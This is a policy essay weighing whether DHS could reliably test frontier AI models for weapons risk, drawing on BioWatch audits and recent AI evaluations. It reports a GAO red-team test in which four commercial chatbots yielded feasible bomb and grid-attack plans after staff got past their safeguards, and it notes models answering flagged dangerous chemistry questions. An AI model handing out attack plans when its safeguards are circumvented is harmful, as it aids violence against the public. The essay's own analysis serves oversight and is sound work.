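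The danger a model poses also depends on the other tools an attacker can get. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities once limited to state weapons programs are spreading because of AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories. The same model could therefore become more dangerous after its evaluation, as those other tools get cheaper.

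Assessors then choose tasks that stand in for the feared outcome, because they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. The cheapest is an exam. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

A newer test, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI built it with the Commerce Department's center, and it has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale withholds the questions so that developers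 cannot train models on them, which avoids the flaw in DHS's 2007 cargo portal tests.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get. An exam for models can't measure this by itself, because it doesn't test novices. A model might answer a question correctly but explain the answer badly, or give a correct explanation to someone who lacks the manual skill to use it.

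For any task, testers have to find out the most the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model may fail because it refuses to answer, the tester's instructions were poor, or it lacks a tool such as web search. Even a model that solves a problem on only one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, although the user would still have to recognize the right answer. To separate ability from willingness, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, and normally only the developer can supply one.

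The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign some people to use the model and others to use only ordinary resources, then see which group does better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

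o3 came out in the spring of 2025, and models of about that generation could outscore virologists on the virology exam without measurably helping beginners in the laboratory. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which an exam measures poorly.

The models may still have helped, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups were of equal size and 10% of the people without AI completed the tasks. AI would have had to raise that share to about 27% for a trial of 153 people to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%, which could still matter if many people attempted such tasks. Models have advanced a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is a baseline for later comparisons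 and cannot show that current models give no help.

Assessors test safeguards separately. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that watches conversations for signs of misuse, and suspend accounts. Assessors try to get past all of these. A refusal rate alone can be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests, and each request were independent, someone who made 300 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Suspending the account after the first few attempts would reduce that chance much more than slightly raising the refusal rate.

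The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

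The decision on Opus 5.5 does not contradict Hong and colleagues. Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial, and a company can reasonably treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is. Setting a threshold also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. Anthropic makes that judgment for Claude, its own product.

### Who does the testing

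Developers have the unrestricted versions of their models, the computing power and the staff to test them quickly. They also have a conflict of interest, because a worrying result can delay a product or make it less useful to customers.

Export rules can make biological testing difficult even for a conscientious company. Showing certain sensitive biological information to a foreign expert can count as an export that needs government permission. Lawfare reports that permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish evaluations in weeks. A company can wait for permission, use only American testers and perhaps get a worse evaluation, or risk breaking the law.

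Private evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit whose researchers helped create the virology exam, supply some of the expertise. They can be franker than developers, but they generally depend on developers for access to unreleased models and cannot see classified information about what terrorists are trying to do.

The Energy Department's national laboratories can test AI models for biological risk, and they have secure facilities and long experience with dangerous biological agents. Los Alamos, which evaluated the PCR tests for BioWatch, announced a partnership with OpenAI in July 2024 to study how AI models could assist with biological laboratory work. Much of the laboratories' other work on AI and weapons is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many models they have examined or how thoroughly.

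The government's main public body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026. When the Commerce Department made the 2025 change, it told the center to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities.

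CAISI has better access to models than NBIC had to other agencies' data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share models before release for national security testing, PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. All five companies provide this access voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

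The government's main center for testing AI models is small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. NBIC gets more than twice as much, and the budget line that appears to fund BioWatch's air sampling gets more than eight times as much. These differences don't show how much each job ought to cost.

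In April 2026, CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. No one has publicly identified an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one while the center publishes nothing.

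Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the center into law. An administration can now rename or reorganize the center much more easily than it could if a statute defined its duties.

### The unpublished testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It made three agencies jointly responsible for a new system of tests: the Treasury Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and the defense of military networks; and DHS, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

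The three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting CISA's director and others. DHS therefore helps design the tests and advises on the results.

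The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10, and again on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

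There is no public sign that the framework includes biological tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Because the framework is unpublished, it could cover more than the order requires, including biological tests.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published test would show developers what to train for and perhaps show attackers which abilities the government considers most useful. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centers, including one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses,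 whose 2013 study helped end Gen-3. Assessors with security clearances could check the work without making it public, so secrecy is not a good reason to go without them.

Coverage is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, citing Reuters, reports that officials have also told companies the tests will leave out open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up such a model, and alter them to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take the model back. Leaving these models out would be a serious gap for biological risk, because testing before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous one out of circulation.

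In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a group that often opposes the administration, Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner notes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, ten days after the order, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It reportedly received approval for a broad release in July.

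The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. "Licensing" may therefore be too strong a word legally, but these events show that the government can delay a model's release. They are not evidence of the quality of its tests, and they happened before the framework was finished.

### What DHS has been asked to do

DHS came closest to this subject in 2024, when its CWMD Office, which then ran BioWatch and NBIC, wrote the *Report on Reducing the Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Threats*. The report responded to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the department to evaluate how AI could be misused to develop such threats and to recommend ways of overseeing the models that posed a risk.

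That report was a policy review based largely on consultation with experts, and it discussed the role safety evaluations and safeguards should play. It did not present results from a DHS testing program. The same executive order that gave DHS this assignment on AI and biological weapons told the Energy Department, not DHS, to build tools to test whether AI models could produce dangerous biological or chemical information.

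Most of that arrangement has ended. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Congress closed the CWMD Office in 2026. Some of the people who worked on the report may still be at DHS, but the department does not appear to have published an update.

DHS also became a member of a joint testing body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2024. The AI Safety Institute chaired it, and the other members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. They were supposed to develop new tests and assess risks together, in areas including biological security. Membership alone does not show that DHS has tested a model. The announcement named CISA as part of DHS's delegation, so DHS's expertise on the taskforce may have been mainly in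 computer security.

Executive Order 14409 gives DHS more authority over AI testing than it had in 2024, but in cybersecurity rather than biology. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, must also help run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, issue directives on defending civilian federal networks, and help hospitals, banks and local governments get defensive tools. Its staff could become good at testing frontier models through this work, and some of what they learn about elicitation and safeguards would apply to biology. They would still need biologists to choose the tasks and interpret the models' answers.

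The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would give DHS a related duty by requiring it to assess each year the terrorism threat from groups that use generative AI. The House passed the bill by voice vote in November 2025, according to *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025). MeriTalk later reported that the bill was still with the Senate's homeland security committee. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

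The bill concerns what terrorists are doing with AI, which is mainly a question for intelligence analysts. An analyst doesn't need to test a model to report that a group uses chatbots to translate propaganda. The answer would still help an evaluator decide which attackers and tasks to simulate. DHS has a reasonable claim to that part of the work because it deals with terrorist threats every day.

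The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would put a mandatory testing program for advanced models in the Energy Department rather than DHS. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including a bill to require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models.

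DHS also gains some experience with AI by buying it, but it has no reliable way to keep what it learns. GAO found that DHS was one of four agencies whose policies did not require collecting lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 GAO tested AI models itself, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to describe how people could use commercial AI tools to cause harm. Its staff tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers.

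GAO reported in November that all four chatbots produced feasible plans. Two plans involved bombs meant to cause mass casualties, two involved attacks on the electrical grid, and none was biological. Each took less than 12 hours to obtain. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got around them with techniques already in common use. The staff checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

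The companies replied that their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO answered that his staff had still obtained the information they wanted. Walsh is right for this kind of test, because an attacker needs only one complete plan.

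GAO does not specialize in AI evaluation, but it got this result with ordinary accounts, patience and advice from experts. It did not need secret access or the developers' permission. Getting past a safeguard once is enough to prove that it can fail, so DHS or almost any other competent investigative agency could run a similar check.

Measuring uplift would have been harder. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, yet GAO's public summary describes no comparison group that tried to write the same plans without AI. The chatbots may well have saved time, but how much is uncertain.

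The tests can't rank the chatbots either, because each model faced only one scenario, according to FedScoop. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. GAO tested the public products with their safeguards switched on, so its results show what got through on those occasions, not the most that each model could do. GAO published its findings about half a year after the tests, and the companies had changed their products by then.

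The same method would be less informative for a biological weapon. An explosives expert can often judge from a written plan whether a bomb would go off, but a beginner may fail to produce a pathogen even with correct instructions, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. GAO could ask microbiologists whether a chatbot's instructions were accurate, but testing whether novices could follow them would require a laboratory, harmless substitute tasks, a comparison group and many weeks of supervised work.

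## What the record predicts about DHS as an assessor of AI models

Using BioWatch to judge whether DHS can assess AI models depends on four claims: that the audits found a real weakness, that the weakness lay in DHS and not just in the difficulty of detecting germs, that DHS still has it, and that testing AI models requires the ability DHS lacked. The audits support the first claim well. They support the second fairly well, because similar faults appeared under several offices and in the border towers. The other two claims are more doubtful.

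Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The comparison below of the two tasks is reconstructed from the audits and accounts of AI testing, and DHS's critics may not accept all of it.

### Where the tasks are alike

There is no agreement on how much help a model must give an attacker before it is too dangerous to release, just as DHS never specified what BioWatch had to detect. DHS's 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction recommended thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses," but FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve.

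A usable threshold depends on facts about attackers as well as models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people seriously try to make a biological weapon over a decade, that 1 in 1,000 would succeed without AI, and that each success would cause 10,000 casualties. The expected toll is 1,000 casualties, and a model that triples the success rate adds 2,000 more. If only five people try, the same model adds 100. A laboratory trial might measure something close to the tripling, but someone else has to estimate the number of attempts and decide how many expected casualties are too many.

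Both kinds of tester also rely on substitutes because nobody can stage a real attack. BioWatch was tested with killed bacteria, and AI models are tested with exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks. The hard step is working out what results from these substitutes imply about a real attack, and DHS never completed it for BioWatch.

Because attacks are rare, almost every BioWatch alarm was false, and the same would be true of alarms at a company that scans millions of conversations for someone planning an attack. Rarity matters less in testing the models themselves, because dangerous models may not be rare. Anthropic already treats at least one of its models as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

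But when attacks are rare, an examiner also gets little feedback. If attacks occurred once every 20 years on average, an examiner whose work prevented nothing would still have about a 78% chance of seeing none in five years. An agency could therefore use badly chosen thresholds for a long time without learning that they were wrong.

Like NBIC, which could not make other agencies share data, a government tester generally can't make a company hand over a version of its model without safeguards. Even NSA can apply the new federal testing framework only to companies that volunteer. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The government has more leverage over AI companies than NBIC had over CDC because it can restrict exports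 of their models, but the Commerce Department, not DHS, imposed the June 2026 restrictions.

### Where the tasks differ

Many tests of AI models are cheap and easy to repeat. GAO, for example, tested four chatbots using ordinary accounts. DHS once tested its cargo portals too few times to support its conclusions, but a tester can ask an AI model a question 1,000 times and estimate how often it answers correctly to within about 3 percentage points.

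This advantage is largest for the least informative tests. A thousand answers to one question are evidence about only that question, and laboratory trials with novices, which are more informative, are still slow.

DHS also would not have to build a network to examine AI models. DHS seems to do its best testing when a bad result can still prevent a purchase, so it might do better with models that other organizations have made and want to sell. This advantage would shrink if the developer had already released the model, or if DHS relied on it for other work.

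The pace of AI development is a serious problem for DHS. The department took 34 months to cancel Gen-3 after the first phase of testing ended. A developer that released a new model every four months would have released eight in that time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a decision about a multibillion-dollar purchase deserves more deliberation than a test report. But DHS also took more than nine years to make the much smaller decision to adopt tests that could distinguish tularemia from its harmless relatives.

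DHS would also have more trouble finding independent experts than it did for BioWatch, when it could turn to the Army, CDC and the national laboratories. People who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them or for private evaluators. Even CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, worked with a private company, Scale AI, on the chemistry exam that FedScoop described. If DHS struggled to tell government laboratories what it needed to know, it will probably find it harder to question a contractor whose staff know far more than its own.

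AI models are easier to test because the tests are cheap and don't require a network, but DHS's tests were already often adequate when capable laboratories ran them. DHS did worst at deciding what it needed to find out and what a result meant, and neither is easier with AI models. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect this weakness to recur than to expect the new task to remove it.

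### Whether to rule DHS out

Nobody seems to have argued in print that BioWatch disqualifies DHS from leading the examination of AI models. The closest argument is in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026), an essay on defense against biological attack. Mauroni writes that Northrop Grumman once offered an improved but more expensive version of BioWatch, and that DHS "lacked the capabilities to adequately test and evaluate" what industry proposed. Mauroni also blames Congress for withholding money and deliberately holding DHS back.

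The case for disqualification is strongest for the decisions a lead examiner can't delegate: which attackers matter, how much help is too much, and when the evidence is strong enough to act. DHS left the equivalent questions about BioWatch unanswered as the program passed from office to office. It set a sensitivity target for Gen-3, but based it on what officials thought the technology could achieve.

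DHS also wrote guidance and a template to help the agencies that protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, assess the risks of AI. GAO examined 17 of the agencies' assessments and recommended that DHS act quickly to fix the remaining gaps in both documents. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, 16 of the 17 considered potential risks, but none measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was. Ten did not connect the risks to the measures meant to reduce them.

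An agency needs both numbers to judge whether a rare disaster deserves more attention than a frequent nuisance. The agencies share the blame for leaving them out, and DHS agreed to update its guidance. Still, this may be the best single piece of evidence for disqualifying DHS, because the subject was AI and the fault was much like BioWatch's. Officials completed the paperwork without the figures that would have made it useful for a decision.

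Ruling out DHS would not produce a better examiner, though. The Federation of American Scientists objected that NSA has no outside check on its threshold for models' hacking ability. Lawfare warns that intelligence agencies or the military could become the fallback if civilian agencies lack capacity. It adds that a review with unknown standards is unlikely to make AI reliably safer.

Any examiner of AI models would face some of the same pressures as BioWatch. Mauroni observes that nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a system that might have detected a real attack. An examiner would likewise be blamed for clearing a model that later helped a terrorist, while few people besides the company would notice an unnecessary restriction. An agency can resist this pressure more easily if it has published its standard in advance.

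### Whether it is still the same department

A defender of DHS could reply that the people, the office and the task have all changed. Congress closed the CWMD Office in 2026, and FEMA now runs the samplers. DHS's new duties in testing AI belong to CISA, its cybersecurity agency, which has never managed BioWatch or NBIC. The cargo portals also showed that a DHS office can correct bad methods within about three years. This is a serious argument, though no prominent advocate seems to have made it about AI.

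DHS may change even more. Representative Delia Ramirez has proposed turning its main components into standalone agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*). If Congress did this, the prediction would have to be about CISA, or whichever successor tested AI models, rather than DHS.

The changes have not clearly been improvements. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often opposes the administration, reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes fears among former officials and industry leaders that CISA can no longer help banks and utilities prepare for AI-assisted attacks. These losses are in computer security, which is supposed to be CISA's strength.

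The government has also lost expertise in biology. By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted that expertise, although the White House is now trying to strengthen defenses against biological attack. The cuts would have left DHS with fewer experts elsewhere in government to consult.

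Earlier changes of management also did not fix BioWatch's main weakness. The program had no performance requirements under the Science and Technology Directorate or the Office of Health Affairs, and GAO had to repeat its advice when the CWMD Office was planning BD21. DHS's 2022 decision to pause BD21 is the best evidence that the department had begun to change.

If the old record is irrelevant, nobody knows how well DHS would assess AI models. That would remove a reason for distrust without justifying confidence.

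### DHS as a source of threat knowledge

A more modest proposal is for DHS to tell testers about attackers and leave the testing to others. The official arrangement already resembles this. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations and works with DHS and other agencies to develop methods and carry out assessments.

DHS proposed something similar in its 2024 report. FedScoop described a plan to teach model evaluators about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including which materials are high-risk and how attackers might spread them. Trainees would need background checks or security clearances. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the CWMD Office at the time, described it in a podcast interview on Audioboom as a centralized source of expertise on these threats.

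This division of labor makes sense because a machine learning specialist may not know which pathogens a real group could obtain, or whether to worry more about a lone biology student or a well-funded organization. In the invented example above, changing the number of people who try to make a weapon cut the added toll from 2,000 casualties to 100. DHS is better placed than CAISI to estimate that number because it works with police, local health officials and intelligence agencies.

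But DHS's record as a source of threat knowledge is not clearly better than its record as a tester. The National Academies criticized the methods of DHS's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, and NBIC's best-informed partners said they learned little from the center. The office that Callahan described no longer exists.

The 2024 report's public recommendations were also general. GZERO Media lists building consensus across agencies, protecting people from prosecution when they report vulnerabilities, and writing new guidelines for sensitive scientific data. These are reasonable policies, but a tester could not use them to decide which attacker or task to simulate. DHS may have been more specific in classified briefings.

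Dividing the work could also leave nobody responsible for deciding how much help a model can give attackers before it is too much, even if DHS describes the attackers and CAISI measures what the model can do. BioWatch divided the work in a similar way. Capable laboratories ran the tests, and DHS was supposed to set the requirements but never did. The arrangement can work only if a named person or agency is responsible for setting the threshold.

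### Whether money and staff would be enough

The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 29, 2026) argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. Callahan is probably the author, since her name appears among the commentary's tags. She would know the effects of losing expertise, because the CWMD Office lost about a tenth of its federal staff in a few months while she ran it.

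People close to the Trump administration have made a similar argument. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to anticipate trends in AI. It urges Congress to give CAISI more money and protect its work from political turnover.

DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, was preparing in June 2026 to hire hundreds of employees after a year of layoffs and buyouts, according to *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026). FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that the Science and Technology Directorate wants to create positions and add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle. With more scientists, the directorate might be better at recognizing a vague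 requirement or a contractor's weak test.

BioWatch needed a performance requirement more than it needed money, and writing one would have cost very little. Mauroni quotes a *New York Times* article that attributes the cancellation of BioWatch's upgrades to a lack of funding. Cost did contribute to the end of Gen-3, but the tests had also gone badly, and DHS paused BD21 because it was unsure what the technology could do.

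The best argument for hiring is that someone has to insist on requirements, and a senior scientist with real authority is more likely to do so than an overworked program manager. DHS might improve more by hiring ten such scientists and letting them delay a program than by hiring 300 technicians. The employees would also have to stay long enough to have an effect. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, from policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a government memo on probationary employees that would have threatened the institute's existence in early 2025 because almost all its staff were on probation. The threat passed, but a newly rebuilt office at DHS would be vulnerable in the same way.

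### How far to update

Suppose that someone who has never heard of BioWatch gives even odds that DHS would be a sound assessor of AI models. How much the record should change this estimate depends on how much likelier such a record is from a weak assessor than from a sound one. If it is twice as likely, the calculation is:

odds that DHS is sound = (1 : 1) × (1 : 2) = 1 : 2, or a 33% chance

The factor of two is invented, but some parts of the record deserve more weight than others. The false alarms should count for little, because a sound assessor looking for such a rare event would have had them too. The rushed deployment of 2003 was largely the White House's doing. The missing requirements are much stronger evidence, because a sound assessor would be unlikely to leave them unwritten for 12 years when its own guidance called for them. But auditors tend to examine troubled programs, so even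 a good department would have some bad audits.

It is easy to count the same fault several times. If five audits of BioWatch's missing requirements were independent evidence that DHS is generally a weak assessor, each with a factor of two, the chance that DHS instead made one bad mistake would fall from 50% to 3%, or 1 in 33. But once one audit has found the requirements missing, the next will very probably find the same thing under either explanation. If the first audit kept its factor of two and each of the four later audits contributed only 1.1, the combined factor would be about 2.9 and the chance about 25%.

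Findings about other programs are more independent, and some favor DHS. If a sound assessor were 1.5 times as likely as an unsound one to produce both the explosives tests and the later portal tests, those tests would raise the 33% estimate to 43%.

The estimate also has to allow for the possibility that the record no longer applies. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the people and the task have changed so much that BioWatch is irrelevant. Starting again from 33%, the chance that DHS is sound becomes:

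(0.6 × 33%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 40%

A harsher critic might assume that a weak assessor is four times as likely as a capable one to produce this record, and that there is only a 10% chance the record is irrelevant, which gives 23%. A defender might choose a factor of 1.5 and a 50% chance of irrelevance, which gives 45%. They would disagree about whether to give DHS the job, but both estimates are far above 3%, and neither person could argue that the record raises DHS's chances above the starting estimate.

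These numbers do not show how DHS ranks against other agencies. GAO found that DHS, the Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration all did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so that fault is a poor reason to prefer one of the other three to DHS. This method would still leave CAISSI at 50% partly because no auditor has examined CAISSI as closely as GAO examined BioWatch.

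### What to look for

The audits support some specific predictions about what DHS would do if it took a larger part in assessing AI models for biological risk. These predictions are inferences, and no official or critic appears to have made them in this form.

DHS will probably report test results without first setting a threshold for concern. For example, it might announce that a model answered 70% of the questions on an exam without having said in advance what score would be alarming. A threshold set before the test, and justified by the harm it was meant to prevent, would count against this prediction. Secrecy alone should not count in the prediction's favor, because DHS could set a good threshold and classify it. GAO or an outside assessor with security clearances could then confirm when DHS had set the threshold and whether DHS had a reason for it.

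An early indication may come from the AI-Assisted Algorithmic Biodetection Prize Challenge, which DHS opened in September 2026 to researchers with ideas for using AI to identify biological threats. DHS will have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more attack, although the contest does not involve judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. If DHS sets minimum standards for detection and false alarms before it sees the entries, that would be modest evidence of improvement.

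DHS will also tend to measure activity, such as the number of models tested, briefings given or evaluators trained, rather than accuracy. Most of BioWatch's grant measures count activity. FedScoop quotes Julie Brewer, a senior official in the Science and Technology Directorate, as saying that the test boxes in New York's subway usually hold about 16 detection technologies. The article gives no figure for how well any of them works, though officials might not discuss error rates at a public event.

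Published error rates would count against this prediction, and DHS could measure them. A developer could secretly train ten of 20 models in a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, then give all 20 to DHS. DHS would report how many of the ten its testers found and how many of the others they wrongly flagged. As with a simulant in a test of an air sampler, it would be uncertain how closely the harmless skill resembled the dangerous one.

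NBIC's history suggests that DHS's reports on AI will tell well-informed partners little they don't already know. If the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act becomes law, DHS's annual assessments will be a good test of this prediction. The bill's sponsor, Representative August Pfluger, wrote in a letter quoted by Capitol Releases that the challenges of countering AI-enabled threats "are not well understood," which leaves plenty of room for a useful report. The prediction would be wrong if evaluators at CAISSI or the AI companies could name tests they had changed because of what DHS told them. Praise from readers outside the field would be weaker evidence, because such readers also liked NBIC's summaries.

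Slow decisions are another likely problem. If DHS joined a biology review with the same 30-day limit as the review of hacking ability, it would probably finish some tests on time but take much longer to decide what the results meant. Several clear recommendations delivered before release would be good evidence against this prediction, while a recommendation that arrived after the developer had replaced the model would support it.

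The record also supports the prediction that DHS will run individual tests competently if it uses capable outside laboratories and a bad result can still stop what is being tested from going ahead. The prediction would be wrong if DHS let developers practice on the test materials, as it did with the cargo portals in 2007, or drew firm conclusions from a handful of runs.

One good piece of work could change the overall estimate considerably. Suppose a sound assessor would set a justified threshold before a test 60% of the time, and a weak assessor would do so 20% of the time. Someone who gave DHS a 33% chance of being sound should raise it to 60% after seeing DHS set such a threshold once, or lower it to 20% after seeing DHS test a model without first setting one.
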